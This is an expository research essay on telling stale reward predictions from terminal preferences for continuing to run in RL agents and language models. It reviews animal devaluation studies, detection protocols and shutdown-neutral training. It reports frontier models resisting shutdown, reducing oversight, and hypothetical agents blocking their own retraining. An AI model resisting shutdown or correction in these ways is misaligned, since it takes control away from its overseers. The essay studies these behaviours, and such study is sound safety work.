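*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) found that sign-trackers remained attracted to a cue after its reward had lost value, although *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* (2019) notes that a later study disputes this. A sudden need for salt and a loss of interest in food may affect attraction to cues differently, so the salt result doesn't show that animals always recalculate a cue's value.

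### The same wiring in an artificial agent

An artificial agent could, like the pigeon, choose a worse action if its predicted value directly favoured that action. Suppose continuing earns 0.4 per step, stopping earns 5 and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that always continues would correctly value continuing at 4 and stopping at 5, and an ordinary greedy agent with these estimates would stop. Now suppose the designers add the value of the running state to the score for continuing, as Dayan and colleagues did for pecking. They give that value a weight ω of 0.3 and each action's advantage over continuing a weight of 0.7. Continuing then scores 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and stopping scores 0.7 × (5 − 4) = 0.7, so the agent continues even though it has correctly learned that stopping is better.

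In this agent, unlike the original one, the size of the value for running matters as well as the difference in value between the two actions. If both actions were worth 10 more, the score for continuing would rise to 4.2 and the score for stopping would stay at 0.7.

The agent still doesn't value running for its own sake. If the reward for continuing falls to 0 and the agent keeps learning at a rate of 0.5, its value for running drops from 4 to 3.43 after three updates. Continuing then scores about 1.03 and stopping about 1.10, so the agent stops. The animals' attraction to signals can fade similarly. Lewon and Domjan describe rats that learned to approach and gnaw a lever when it preceded food, then did so less once the food stopped coming. So a prediction can motivate behavior because of how it is connected to action, and still lose that force when the reward stops.

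Standard learning algorithms don't include this connection, so designers would have to add it or training would have to produce something like it. Evolution may have built it into animals because approaching signs of food usually helps them eat. There is no equally general reason for an artificial agent's predictions to favour the action that keeps it running. The animal experiments don't provide one either, because none gave an animal a choice between staying active and stopping, and the pigeons were just as active when they didn't peck the key.

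The salt experiment is the hardest to apply to artificial agents. A rat's need for sodium changes what salt is worth to it before any further learning. The continue-or-stop agent has no internal state that changes what a reward is worth. The value it places on running could change without new experience only if its designers gave it such a state and a way to take that state into account when it chooses.

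## Telling a stale prediction from a terminal preference

The continue-or-stop agent keeps running. It may be acting on a stale prediction, meaning a forecast of reward that was once accurate, or it may have a terminal preference for running. Its designers can't tell which by watching it in its training environment, because many different sets of preferences lead to the same choices there. They have to change something and see how the agent responds, and some changes reveal much more than others.

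### Different wants, same choices

A far-sighted agent and a short-sighted agent can assign the same values to continuing and stopping for different reasons. The far-sighted agent wants reward from the environment. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values continuing at 10 and stopping at 0, as before. The short-sighted agent has a discount factor of 0 and doesn't care about that reward. It wants to be in states with a high learned value, so each step of running is worth 10 to it and stopping is worth 0. If both agents choose by the softmax rule, they also make mistakes equally often.

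The same construction works in any environment. If a short-sighted agent's immediate rewards equal a far-sighted agent's action values, the two agents score every action identically in every state.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a more general result for agents that get a bonus for acting unpredictably and therefore take every action sometimes. Exactly one reward function fits any given combination of such a policy, a discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, and a value for each state. The policy therefore gives no direct information about the values. In the continue-or-stop example, each of the two actions has an unknown reward, but an observer can measure only one independent probability, so the value of running remains undetermined.

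A softmax agent with any of the wants in this table would behave the same way:

| Discount factor | Reward for each step of continuing | Reward for stopping | Value of always continuing | Advantage of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −20 | −10 | 10 |

The last agent loses 1 on every step and keeps running only because it would lose 20 by stopping. An observer who thought it was attached to running would believe nearly the opposite of the truth.

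*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which reward functions can't be told apart from behaviour, even with unlimited data. For softmax agents, two kinds of change to the reward function leave behaviour the same. One is potential-based shaping, which explains the differences between the three rows with a discount factor of 0.9. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. The behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action reveals even less about its reward function. If it always continues, an observer learns only that the reward for stopping is less than ten times the reward for continuing.

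This ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants to reproduce the agent's best behaviour in the same environment, because any reward function that fits will do. It matters when the environment changes. Suppose each step of continuing takes an agent to a workshop or a yard with equal probability. One agent gets a reward of 1 in either place, and another gets 2 in the workshop and 0 in the yard. Both average 1 per step, so they behave alike. If the designers close the workshop, the first agent still gets 1 per step and the second gets nothing.

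Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this point for rewards that depend on an action's outcome. When an action's outcomes change, a reward function that fits all the earlier behaviour can imply any average reward for that action.

The two readings of the running agent are hardest to separate when running itself earns the reward. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, defines a terminal continuation objective as maximising the expected value of

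Σ γᵗ · 1[aliveₜ]

where 1[aliveₜ] is 1 while the agent is running and 0 afterwards. An agent for which survival is only instrumental maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t. If the reward is 1 for every running step and 0 afterwards, these are the same formula. "Maximise reward" and "maximise time running" then recommend the same action in every situation the environment can produce. The difference lies entirely in what the agent would do if the reward were something else.

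### What a change of environment can add

Cao and colleagues show that observing behavior driven by the same reward function under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover that function up to a constant added at every step. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that two discount factors in a single environment are enough only if that environment meets a further condition. In the table, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 would distinguish the first agent from the third. The first would still continue, because continuing would be worth 2 and stopping 0, while the third would stop, because continuing would be worth 4 and stopping 10.

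Designers usually can't adjust a finished agent's discount factor, so they have to change the environment instead. They also need to know how the agent discounts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents that don't discount rewards by a fixed factor per step. Under hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human choice, a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. Skalse and Abate prove that, for such agents, behaviour alone doesn't provide enough information to identify even the best policy.

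An agent that discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of an outcome t steps away by 1 + kt, can reverse its choices as time passes. In Skalse and Abate's example, with k = 1, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16 and the later benefit is worth 30. Before buying, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it buys the membership. When the time comes to exercise, it values going ahead at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. An agent that discounted this way might likewise accept a plan to shut down later and then refuse when the time came, even if it had no terminal preference for running and what it wanted had not changed.

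### Six changes and what they predict

Suppose three agents with ordinary discounting have each been earning a reward of 1 per step for running. Stopping earns a reward of 0.1, so an agent that expects no reward from running has a reason to stop.

The agent with a correctable prediction usually chooses the action with the higher stored value, sometimes tries the other one, and keeps learning. The agent with a frozen prediction has the same stored values, but its weights are fixed and it doesn't explore. The agent with a terminal preference is a planner that forecasts reward accurately but counts each step of running as worth 1 regardless of reward.

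| Change | Correctable prediction | Frozen prediction | Terminal preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward removed, learning on | Runs for a while, then stops | Becomes a correctable prediction | Keeps running while predicting no reward |
| Reward removed, weights fixed | Becomes a frozen prediction and keeps running | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Agent informed that the reward is gone | Stops at once if it can plan with the news, otherwise only after new experience | Keeps running, unless its fixed weights can use the news | Accepts the news and keeps running |
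| Stopping made to pay | Stops after learning about the payment | Keeps running | Keeps running, unless it also wants the payment enough |
| New means of staying on offered after the reward has gone | May use it at first, then gives it up | Ignores it if it stores only action values | Uses it for as long as it works |
| Chance to block its own retraining | No reason to block | No reason to block, unless it can foresee the effects | Blocks retraining that would make it stop |

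These predictions depend on the agents' designs as well as their wants, which is why several cells contain an "unless".

### Removing the reward

Removing the reward while the weights are fixed doesn't separate any of the three agents, because an agent can't lower its forecast without learning. An agent that keeps running could have either a stale forecast or a terminal preference. If it does stop, its running must have depended on the reward.

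Animal researchers face the same problem. In a standard devaluation test, a rat learns to press a lever for food, the researchers make the food less attractive, and the rat can then press the lever again but gets no food. Withholding the food keeps the rat from learning anything new about what a press brings, much as fixed weights do in an artificial agent. *Predictive representations* (2024) gives the usual interpretation that a rat that presses less is pursuing the food as a goal, while one that keeps pressing is acting from habit. Rats tend to press less after moderate training and to keep pressing after extensive training or damage to the prefrontal cortex. Researchers don't take persistent pressing as evidence that a rat wants to press levers for its own sake.

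Persistence can also have more than one cause. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi et al. (2017) trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days before devaluing the food. Only the 8-day group responded to the loss of value. The 16-day group could have persisted out of habit after such extensive training, but the 2-day group had little time to form a habit.

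*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes an experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and some were then fed until they were full. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones when pressing brought no food, but gave up after a few trials when it did. They had never eaten this food on a full stomach, so they had to experience it before its value fell. Without the second test, in which they could learn the food's new value, the full rats' pressing would have seemed to have nothing to do with wanting food.

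Designers can therefore tell a correctable prediction from a terminal preference by leaving learning on and waiting long enough. At the decay rate calculated earlier for a learning rate of 0.5, the forecasting agent's estimate falls below the token reward of 0.1 after 90 unrewarded steps, and the agent then stops. If the agent is still running after 500 steps, a stale estimate of this kind can't be the reason.

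An actor can keep staying active out of habit after its critic has corrected the reward prediction, so persistence alone doesn't establish a terminal preference. Enough training might also weaken a terminal preference, making it look like a prediction that experience had corrected.

Unlike a rat, a software agent can be copied, so designers can remove the reward for two copies and leave learning on in only one. If the copy that can still learn stops after about 90 steps and the other keeps running, a stale forecast is by far the best explanation. If the forecast is stored as a single number, which is rare in large networks, designers can also change it from 10 to 0 and see whether the agent stops.

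### Telling the agent that the reward is gone

Information about the reward helps only if the agent can use it. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) compares simulated agents that store different information. The agents learned about a change in one part of a maze, then had to make choices elsewhere in it before they had any further experience.

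An agent with cached values failed to adapt to either a new reward or a blocked passage. A planner with a model of the maze could handle both. A third design stores a successor representation, a forecast of how much time the agent will spend in each state, with later steps discounted. It stores the reward for each state separately and multiplies the two. This agent found the new reward but walked toward the blocked passage.

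In the continue-or-stop example, the successor agent would store 10 discounted steps of running and a reward of 1 per step. If it learned that the reward was now 0, its value for running would fall from 10 to 0 immediately. A cached-value agent stores only the product, so it can't make this correction. Russek and colleagues stress that such differences are categorical, meaning that changing the learning rate can't make an agent pass a test that its design makes it fail.

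*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version of this test for people. Participants saw two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they chose between the two opening images, which they hadn't seen since the change. A person who switched their preference must have combined the old information with the new.

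If an agent keeps running after its designers tell it that running no longer pays, they need to know whether it understood. They could test this by giving it a second choice that depends on the same news. Suppose it can run in room A or room B, and only A used to pay. The designers tell it that A no longer pays and that B now does. If it moves to B, it has understood. They then tell it that B no longer pays either and offer it the token reward for stopping. If it still keeps running, it is much more likely to have a terminal preference for running.

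The agent might also doubt the designers' claim that the reward is gone. Running is worth 10 if the reward is still there, so even a 1 per cent chance that the designers are wrong makes running worth 0.1, as much as the token reward for stopping. The designers would need to offer a larger reward for stopping or use an agent that has good reason to trust them.

### Paying the agent to stop

An agent can keep running after the reward has gone because it loses almost nothing by doing so. Rewarding it for stopping gives it more to lose. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) tests a simulated agent both ways. In the first phase, pressing a lever earns a reward of 1 half the time, and leisure always earns 0.1. In one version of the second phase, pressing earns nothing and leisure still earns 0.1. In the other, called omission, pressing also earns nothing, but leisure earns 0.1 half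 the time and 1.1 the other half, an average of 0.6. An agent that keeps pressing therefore gives up six times as much reward per trial under omission. The first phase varies from 100 to 2,000 trials, so the simulation also shows how the amount of earlier training affects persistence.

In earlier examples where stopping earned a reward of 20, an agent that kept exploring and learning eventually stopped, while one that no longer learned kept running. A planner whose only goal is to run would also keep running, because the reward doesn't count toward that goal.

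If the planner also valued reward, it would stop running for any reward above 10, because each step would still be worth 1 to it even when running no longer earned reward. A frozen agent that could compare its stored value with a displayed reward for stopping would have the same threshold, so the threshold alone doesn't show where the value of running comes from.

The designers could tell these two agents apart by shortening the run. Suppose they announce that they will shut the agent down after three more steps, and offer 5 for stopping now. The planner, which values running for its own sake, accepts because three more steps are worth only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 to it. The frozen agent refuses because its stored value for running is still 10, which the announcement can't change.

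### Offering a new way to keep running

A habit is tied to particular actions, while an agent that wants to run should use any action that keeps it running. A standard animal experiment also tests for a new action. As *The amygdala* defines it, an animal first learns that a signal such as a tone precedes food, then gets a lever that produces the tone without food. If the animal learns to press the lever, the tone has become rewarding enough to reinforce a new action.

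Rigoli describes a version in which Parkinson and colleagues devalued the food before the lever appeared by pairing the food with a chemical that made the rats sick. The rats still pressed the lever to get the signal. Rigoli takes this as proof that they valued the signal as an end in itself.

The result shows that the rats weren't pressing because they expected to enjoy the food, but a stale prediction could also produce it. Suppose the signal has a stored value of 1, which the rats learned before the food made them sick, and they haven't seen the signal since. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, the first press raises the lever's value from 0 to 0.45, although no food arrives. The signal's value then falls to 0.5 because no reward follows it. The lever's value stays at 0.45 after the second press, drops to about 0.34 after the third and keeps falling. On this account,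 the rats learn a new action from a stale prediction and later give it up. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to see whether pressing outlasted the signal's stored value.

A related experiment by Rescorla is also open to both readings. Animals learned that a light predicted food and then that a tone predicted the light. After the food lost its value, they no longer responded to the light but still responded to the tone. Rigoli concludes that the tone had become an incentive independent of food. The tone may instead have kept the value it gained from the light while the food still had value.

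For an artificial agent, the new means might be a button that postpones a scheduled shutdown. A frozen agent that stores only action values has no learned value for pressing the button and will probably ignore it. A frozen agent that stores state values and can look one step ahead will predict that the button leads to the running state, which has a stored value of 10, and will press the button every time. Pressing it therefore rules out a simple habit, but either a stale state value or a terminal preference could still explain the behavior.

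### Blocking its own retraining

An agent with a terminal preference for running has a reason to block retraining if it expects to stop afterwards. If it values running forever at 10 and being stopped at 0, it would give up anything worth less than 10 to prevent the retraining. An agent with a correctable prediction has no such reason, because it only compares the stored values of its actions.

Yet a planner with a different goal might block retraining too. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) summarises Steve Omohundro's argument that a rational system with almost any goal benefits from keeping that goal unchanged. An agent that wants cans would resist retraining that made it stop collecting them. A planner with a stale forecast might also resist, if it still counted running as worth 10 and could foresee that retraining would make it stop. The paper also concludes that shutdown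 tests on language models don't demonstrate a survival drive like an animal's.

We learn more from what kind of retraining an agent resists than from the fact that it resists. Suppose the designers plan to shut the agent down after 100 steps, but guarantee it another 1,000 if it accepts retraining that removes its interest in running. An agent that only wants to run should accept, because it would run longer. An agent that wants cans should accept only if it expects to get more cans. If the agent refuses in order to protect its present goals, it probably wants something besides running.

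### Altman's protocol for detecting terminal continuation

Altman proposes a different approach, the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol, which looks for statistical traces of a terminal preference in records of an agent's behavior. He accepts that an agent that values survival for its own sake may behave just like one that values it as a means. He hypothesizes that a second system, trained on these records, will represent the two kinds of agent differently.

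The experiment uses a 10-by-10 grid with a goal and a trap that shuts the agent down. Type A agents maximise the time they stay alive, and Type B agents maximise task reward. Other agents act at random, move in cycles, imitate Type A or show highly varied behaviour. Each record covers 100 steps and lists seven numbers per step: the agent's position (two numbers), its action, its reward, a safety signal, its closeness to the goal and whether it is alive.

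Altman feeds these records to a quantum Boltzmann machine, a network that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics but runs on ordinary computers. It has eight hidden units, which learn patterns in the records. He divides them into two halves and calculates the entropy of one half:

S = −Tr(ρ log ρ)

Here ρ is a matrix that describes the possible states of that half, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The entropy is 0 if the half is in one definite state and rises with uncertainty about the state. Altman treats high entropy as a sign that the two halves are tightly linked, and predicts that Type A records will produce high entropy. To classify an agent as Type A, the protocol also requires three other measures to exceed set thresholds, and it rejects records with strongly repetitive behaviour.

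In the main test, the protocol classified every agent correctly. Average entropy was 0.381 higher for Type A than for Type B. Altman also built agents that gave continuation a weight between 0 and 1, and found a correlation of 0.934 between this weight and average entropy across 11 settings.

These figures look less secure beside the other results. The main test had only 30 records for each type of agent, although the protocol specifies at least 100. A later run with nominally the same settings gave a gap of 0.577, and other experiments on similar agents gave gaps of 0.241 and 0.0375. The correlation is between averages of 20 records each, and individual records varied so much that the whole rise in average entropy, from 0.60 to 0.84, was smaller than the typical spread at either end. Even the agents whose only objective was to continue averaged far below the detection threshold of 1.97.

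The protocol also wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the agents with highly varied behaviour and between 40 and 75 per cent of the imitators, exceeding its limit of 25 per cent. When Altman applied the trained network to agents in a corridor instead of a grid, the gap disappeared (−0.035). He presents the work as a first step and says these failures rule out practical use for now.

He also reports that only the quantum model separated the two types, but his own comparison casts doubt on this. An ordinary Boltzmann machine scored 0.000 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This means it ranked every Type B record above every Type A record, so it separated the types perfectly, but in the opposite direction from the one he predicted.

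The formula Altman prints for the hidden units' energy has no term connecting one hidden unit to another, so the two halves are independent once the input is fixed. The entropy of one half is then just the sum of its units' separate entropies. Unless his program uses a different formula, the measure reflects how uncertain the individual units are, not how tightly the halves are linked.

Even a perfect version of the protocol would give identical scores to two agents with identical records, because it works only from records of behaviour. In the continue-or-stop example, every record would consist of the same step, continuing for a reward of 1, whichever objective the agent had. The gridworld avoids this problem because staying alive and reaching a goal usually require different movements. The hidden structure that Altman measures is in the network that reads the records, not in the agent.

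Altman fixed the correct labels when he built the agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol would work on preferences that an agent had acquired in training. No independent replication has turned up so far. The test also lacked an agent with a stale prediction, which would be easy to add by rewarding an agent for staying alive, freezing its weights and then removing the reward. That agent would avoid the trap and ignore the goal, much like a Type A agent, and the protocol would probably classify its stale prediction as a terminal preference.

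## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Altman tested his protocol on agents that moved around a small grid. Developers train large language models with some of the same algorithms they use for simpler agents, so a language model could also learn a value for running. It is less clear where the model would store that value, and several common training methods never compute one.

### What running means for a language model

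A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, and its action is the next token. One special token ends the response, so it is the nearest equivalent of the "stop" action.

In maths and coding tasks, the reward usually arrives once, when a program marks the finished answer right (1) or wrong (0). Without discounting, the value of a half-written response is the probability that the model will end up with the right answer. Suppose a model would be right 60 per cent of the time if it answered now and 80 per cent if it reasoned for longer. Continuing is then worth 0.8 and stopping 0.6. Once further reasoning no longer helps, the two values are equal. The model gets no reward just for running, so it is more like the agent with the five-step task than the continue-or-stop agent.

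Many developers shift this balance by subtracting a small penalty at each token for drift from the model's earlier behaviour. If the penalty averaged 0.0005 per token, 400 more tokens of reasoning would lower the total reward by 0.2 and cancel the gain in this example. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that such a penalty discourages long responses. It counters this with a reward for length, which consistently led to longer responses and better reasoning.

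Ending a response is also very different from shutdown. A chatbot that finishes one response is still available for the next prompt, whereas a shutdown could interrupt a long task that spans many responses. So a model could learn to write at length without learning to avoid shutdown.

### Training with and without a critic

PPO trains a critic alongside the language model. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) says that this critic is itself a large language model and roughly doubles the resources needed for training.

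Two popular alternatives, GRPO and RLOO, have no critic. Both sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group from each response's reward, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses. If one response in four is correct, GRPO gives it a score of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong response −0.25. RLOO gives the correct response 1 and each wrong one about −0.33. Neither method stores a value for a half-written response, so there is no critic that could assign a high value to running.

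A model can still learn to run for longer under these methods. Suppose two long responses are right and two short ones are wrong. GRPO gives every token in the long responses a score of 0.5 and every token in the short ones a score of −0.5. Training then makes the model more likely to keep reasoning, although no part of the system has estimated the value of doing so.

Even when developers use PPO, they don't normally release the critic, because the model can generate text without it. Any effect the critic had on the released model must be stored in the model's weights, either as a disposition to act in certain ways or as an internal representation.

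### A critic's mistake that became a habit

One training failure shows how such a disposition can arise. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examines models that should have learned to reason at length but wrote shorter and shorter responses. Their critics started as copies of a reward model, which had learned to score only finished responses and tended to give lower scores to earlier parts of a response. The critics therefore undervalued those parts, which inflated the advantages of the tokens that followed, especially the earliest ones. The paper concludes that this is why the models learned to write less.

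The researchers solved this by training the critic before the actor. They kept the language model fixed, let it write many responses, and trained the critic on the actual returns until its predictions were accurate. *VAPO* (2025) describes the same collapse and remedy, and adds that the earlier method, VC-PPO, set λ to 1 for the critic and 0.95 for the actor. If the critic also used 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away would contribute only 0.6 per cent of its size to the critic's target. The actor's lower setting speeds up learning but leaves it partly exposed to the critic's errors, as the earlier calculation with λ showed.

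In this case the critic's error made the models stop sooner, and deleting the critic afterwards would not in itself have undone the habit.

Critics for language models can also predict poorly in general. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compared a critic's predictions with a more direct estimate of the chance of success, made by having the model finish the same partial response many times. Throughout training, the chance of success often changed sharply within a response while the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat, in both correct and incorrect responses. *TPPO* (2026) likewise finds that standard PPO critics fail to follow such changes.

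A critic that predicts the same value in every state weakens the actor's training signal for continuing, even when continuing is better. If continuing is worth 0.8 and stopping 0.6, a critic that always predicts 0.7 would give continuing a prediction error of 0 and stopping an average error of −0.1. The difference of 0.1 is half the true difference in value.

### Forecasts of success inside the model

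A language model may contain a forecast of reward even if nobody has trained a critic. Choi and colleagues looked for such a forecast with a probe, a simple formula that predicts something from a model's internal activity. Their probe predicted how often the model would solve a problem, using activity from the end of the prompt and from the reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty about each token. They trained it to predict the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, so that it would not merely score the response its inputs came from.

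The models tested had between 1.5 billion and 120 billion parameters. The probe was competitive with a separate critic and often more accurate, although it had the advantage of access to the model's reasoning, which the critic lacked.

Choi and colleagues then used the probe in place of a critic during training, and this method outperformed a leading version of GRPO. The forecast influences learning here only because an outside program reads it and uses it to calculate the updates. This doesn't show that the model uses the forecast when generating text.

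Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model needs such signals. They trained a small network by temporal-difference learning to predict success from a model's internal activity, and found that the network could rely on less than 1 per cent of the units in a layer, which they call "value neurons". They also found "dopamine neurons", whose activity tracks prediction errors as the model reasons.

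Setting the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero had large effects:

| Test | Normal accuracy | Accuracy without the value neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths), four layers tested separately | 75.2% | 1.2% to 37.0% |
| GSM8K (maths), one layer | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions), one layer | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall), one layer | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall), one layer | 27.2% | 24.2% |

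Removing random units instead of the value neurons left accuracy on MATH500 between 73.4 and 77.0 per cent. The model's reasoning depends on the value neurons, but possibly for something other than their forecasts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the value neurons may overlap with units whose activity is unusually large, and removing those could disrupt many kinds of computation. The forecasts were also only modestly accurate. Before the model had written anything, they averaged 0.67 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the length of the question alone scored 0.62.

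A more informative experiment would change the forecast while leaving the rest of the model intact. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer. It studied a Llama model learning simple reward tasks from its prompt and found internal features that tracked action values and prediction errors. When the researchers forced a prediction-error feature to a negative value, the model's later activity matched the correct values less closely.

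If larger models do the same in ordinary use, a language model with fixed weights may still be able to correct a forecast during a conversation. It would be less bound to its original forecast than the frozen continue-or-stop agent, at least until the conversation ended.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of pushing a model's activity in a direction associated with correct answers. The model's outputs changed, but none of the methods consistently improved its answers to new questions. One method raised reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random push of the same size. These tests were small, but the result is what one would expect if activity in that direction only forecast success, since changing a forecast doesn't necessarily change the outcome.

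### A signal that changes choices

Researchers have found a signal that does control choices, but the choices are between tasks. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, repeatedly offered two models pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model completed. They converted the choices into a utility score for each task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's internal activity. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

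The probe's weights define a direction in the model's activity. In Gemma, the researchers pushed the activity for one task along this direction and the activity for the other task against it. Depending on the sign and size of the push, the probability that the model chose a given task ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Pushing along a random direction had no effect.

The signal also changed with the model's preferences. Gemma scored harmless tasks above harmful ones under its usual assistant persona, but the order reversed when a prompt gave it an evil persona. A separate text-reading network showed no reversal, so the probe was probably not just responding to what the tasks were about.

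Gilg and colleagues measured how favourably a model represents a task. This signal ranks options, and changing it changes the model's choice, so it is better evidence of a working preference than the studies of success forecasts provide. But the action values in the continue-or-stop example also rank options and change the choice when altered, and they are forecasts of reward. The measurement therefore doesn't settle whether the model favours the task for its own sake. The tasks were mostly ordinary requests, so we can't infer from the results how either model would score staying active.

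### Training agents to be neutral about run length

Designers could try to train away a preference about how long an agent runs, instead of looking for one. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a good five-step run to a bad one, but would have no preference between a five-step run and a ten-step run. These are revealed preferences, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

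Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probabilities of different run lengths. Suppose it would score 2 for a short run and 4 for a long run, with a 10 per cent chance of a long run. Interfering with shutdown would raise that chance to 90 per cent but lower the score for either length by 0.5. An agent that maximised its expected score would interfere, because that raises the expected score from 2.2 to 3.3. Thornley's agent adds up the scores for the two lengths without weighting them by probability. The total is 6 if it does nothing and 5 if it interferes, so it does nothing. It might correctly predict a high reward from a long run and still not accept a lower score to make one more likely.

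Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave this way in small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. In one example, the agent has two steps and can reach a coin worth 2. Pressing the button gives it a third step, which lets it reach a coin worth 4. An agent whose reward is the value of its coins should always press the button.

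To make agents neutral, the researchers had them play the same grid 32 times in a row and reduced the reward for choosing the same run length repeatedly. The reward for a coin of value c is

d^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current run, a is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of lengths available, and d is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate.

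With d at 0.9 and two run lengths, an agent that always chose the long run and collected the best coin would earn about 15.9 over the 32 runs. An agent that chose the length at random with equal odds would earn about 32.7 on average.

Cullen and colleagues scored the trained agents on grids or prompts they hadn't seen. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that an agent collects, given the run length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is:

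−Σ pₗ log₂ pₗ

where pₗ is the probability of choosing length l. With two lengths, the score is 1 for an even split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one. A score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time.

| Training method | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, neutrality reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, neutrality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
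| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C, another actor–critic method | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.77 |
| RLOO, used on a language model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.96 |

The scores for neutrality training come from the paper's summary, and its detailed results differ from these scores by less than 0.01. The language model, Llama-3.2-3B, read a description of the grid and picked one of five courses of action. In 1,000 test cases, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run the other 564 times.

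The researchers had worried that using critics might make training unstable, since the reward for the same action in the same situation depends on earlier runs that the agent can't see. But agents trained with PPO and A2C, which both use critics, still learned to be fairly neutral.

These results show that reward design can create or largely remove a preference about run length, at least in small settings. The ordinary agents earned nothing for running itself, yet they chose one run length almost every time, probably because they preferred longer runs as a means of reaching better coins. Cullen and colleagues didn't try the method on agents that already valued running for its own sake, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would remove a terminal preference.

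Neutrality also reduces performance in a way the usefulness score doesn't measure. In the example grid, an ordinary agent collects 4 every time and a perfectly neutral one averages 3, yet both have a usefulness of 1. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues more generally that technical solutions to the problem carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't measure usefulness in the everyday sense, which they plan to test separately.

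They also gave the language models 100 prompts in which reducing human oversight would bring a higher expected reward. Models with ordinary training chose to reduce oversight 91 per cent of the time, and models with neutrality training 47 per cent. This is a large drop, but a model that had learned to choose at random between two plausible options would score about the same as the second group. A rate well below half would be better evidence that the training had made models unwilling to give something up for a longer run.

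### Shutdown tests on language models

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested whether existing language models accept shutdown. They gave thirteen models a simple task and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. Thorstad reports that three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, did so between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when they had no instruction to allow the shutdown.

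The wording of the instructions greatly affected resistance. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An instruction that gave shutdown priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2 per cent. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their general instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Some models resisted up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

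In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why this happens. They used a similar test with a stricter standard, counting anything but immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 trials when given no instruction about shutdown, in 84 per cent when told in advance to comply, and in 100 per cent when told clearly that shutdown took precedence over the task.

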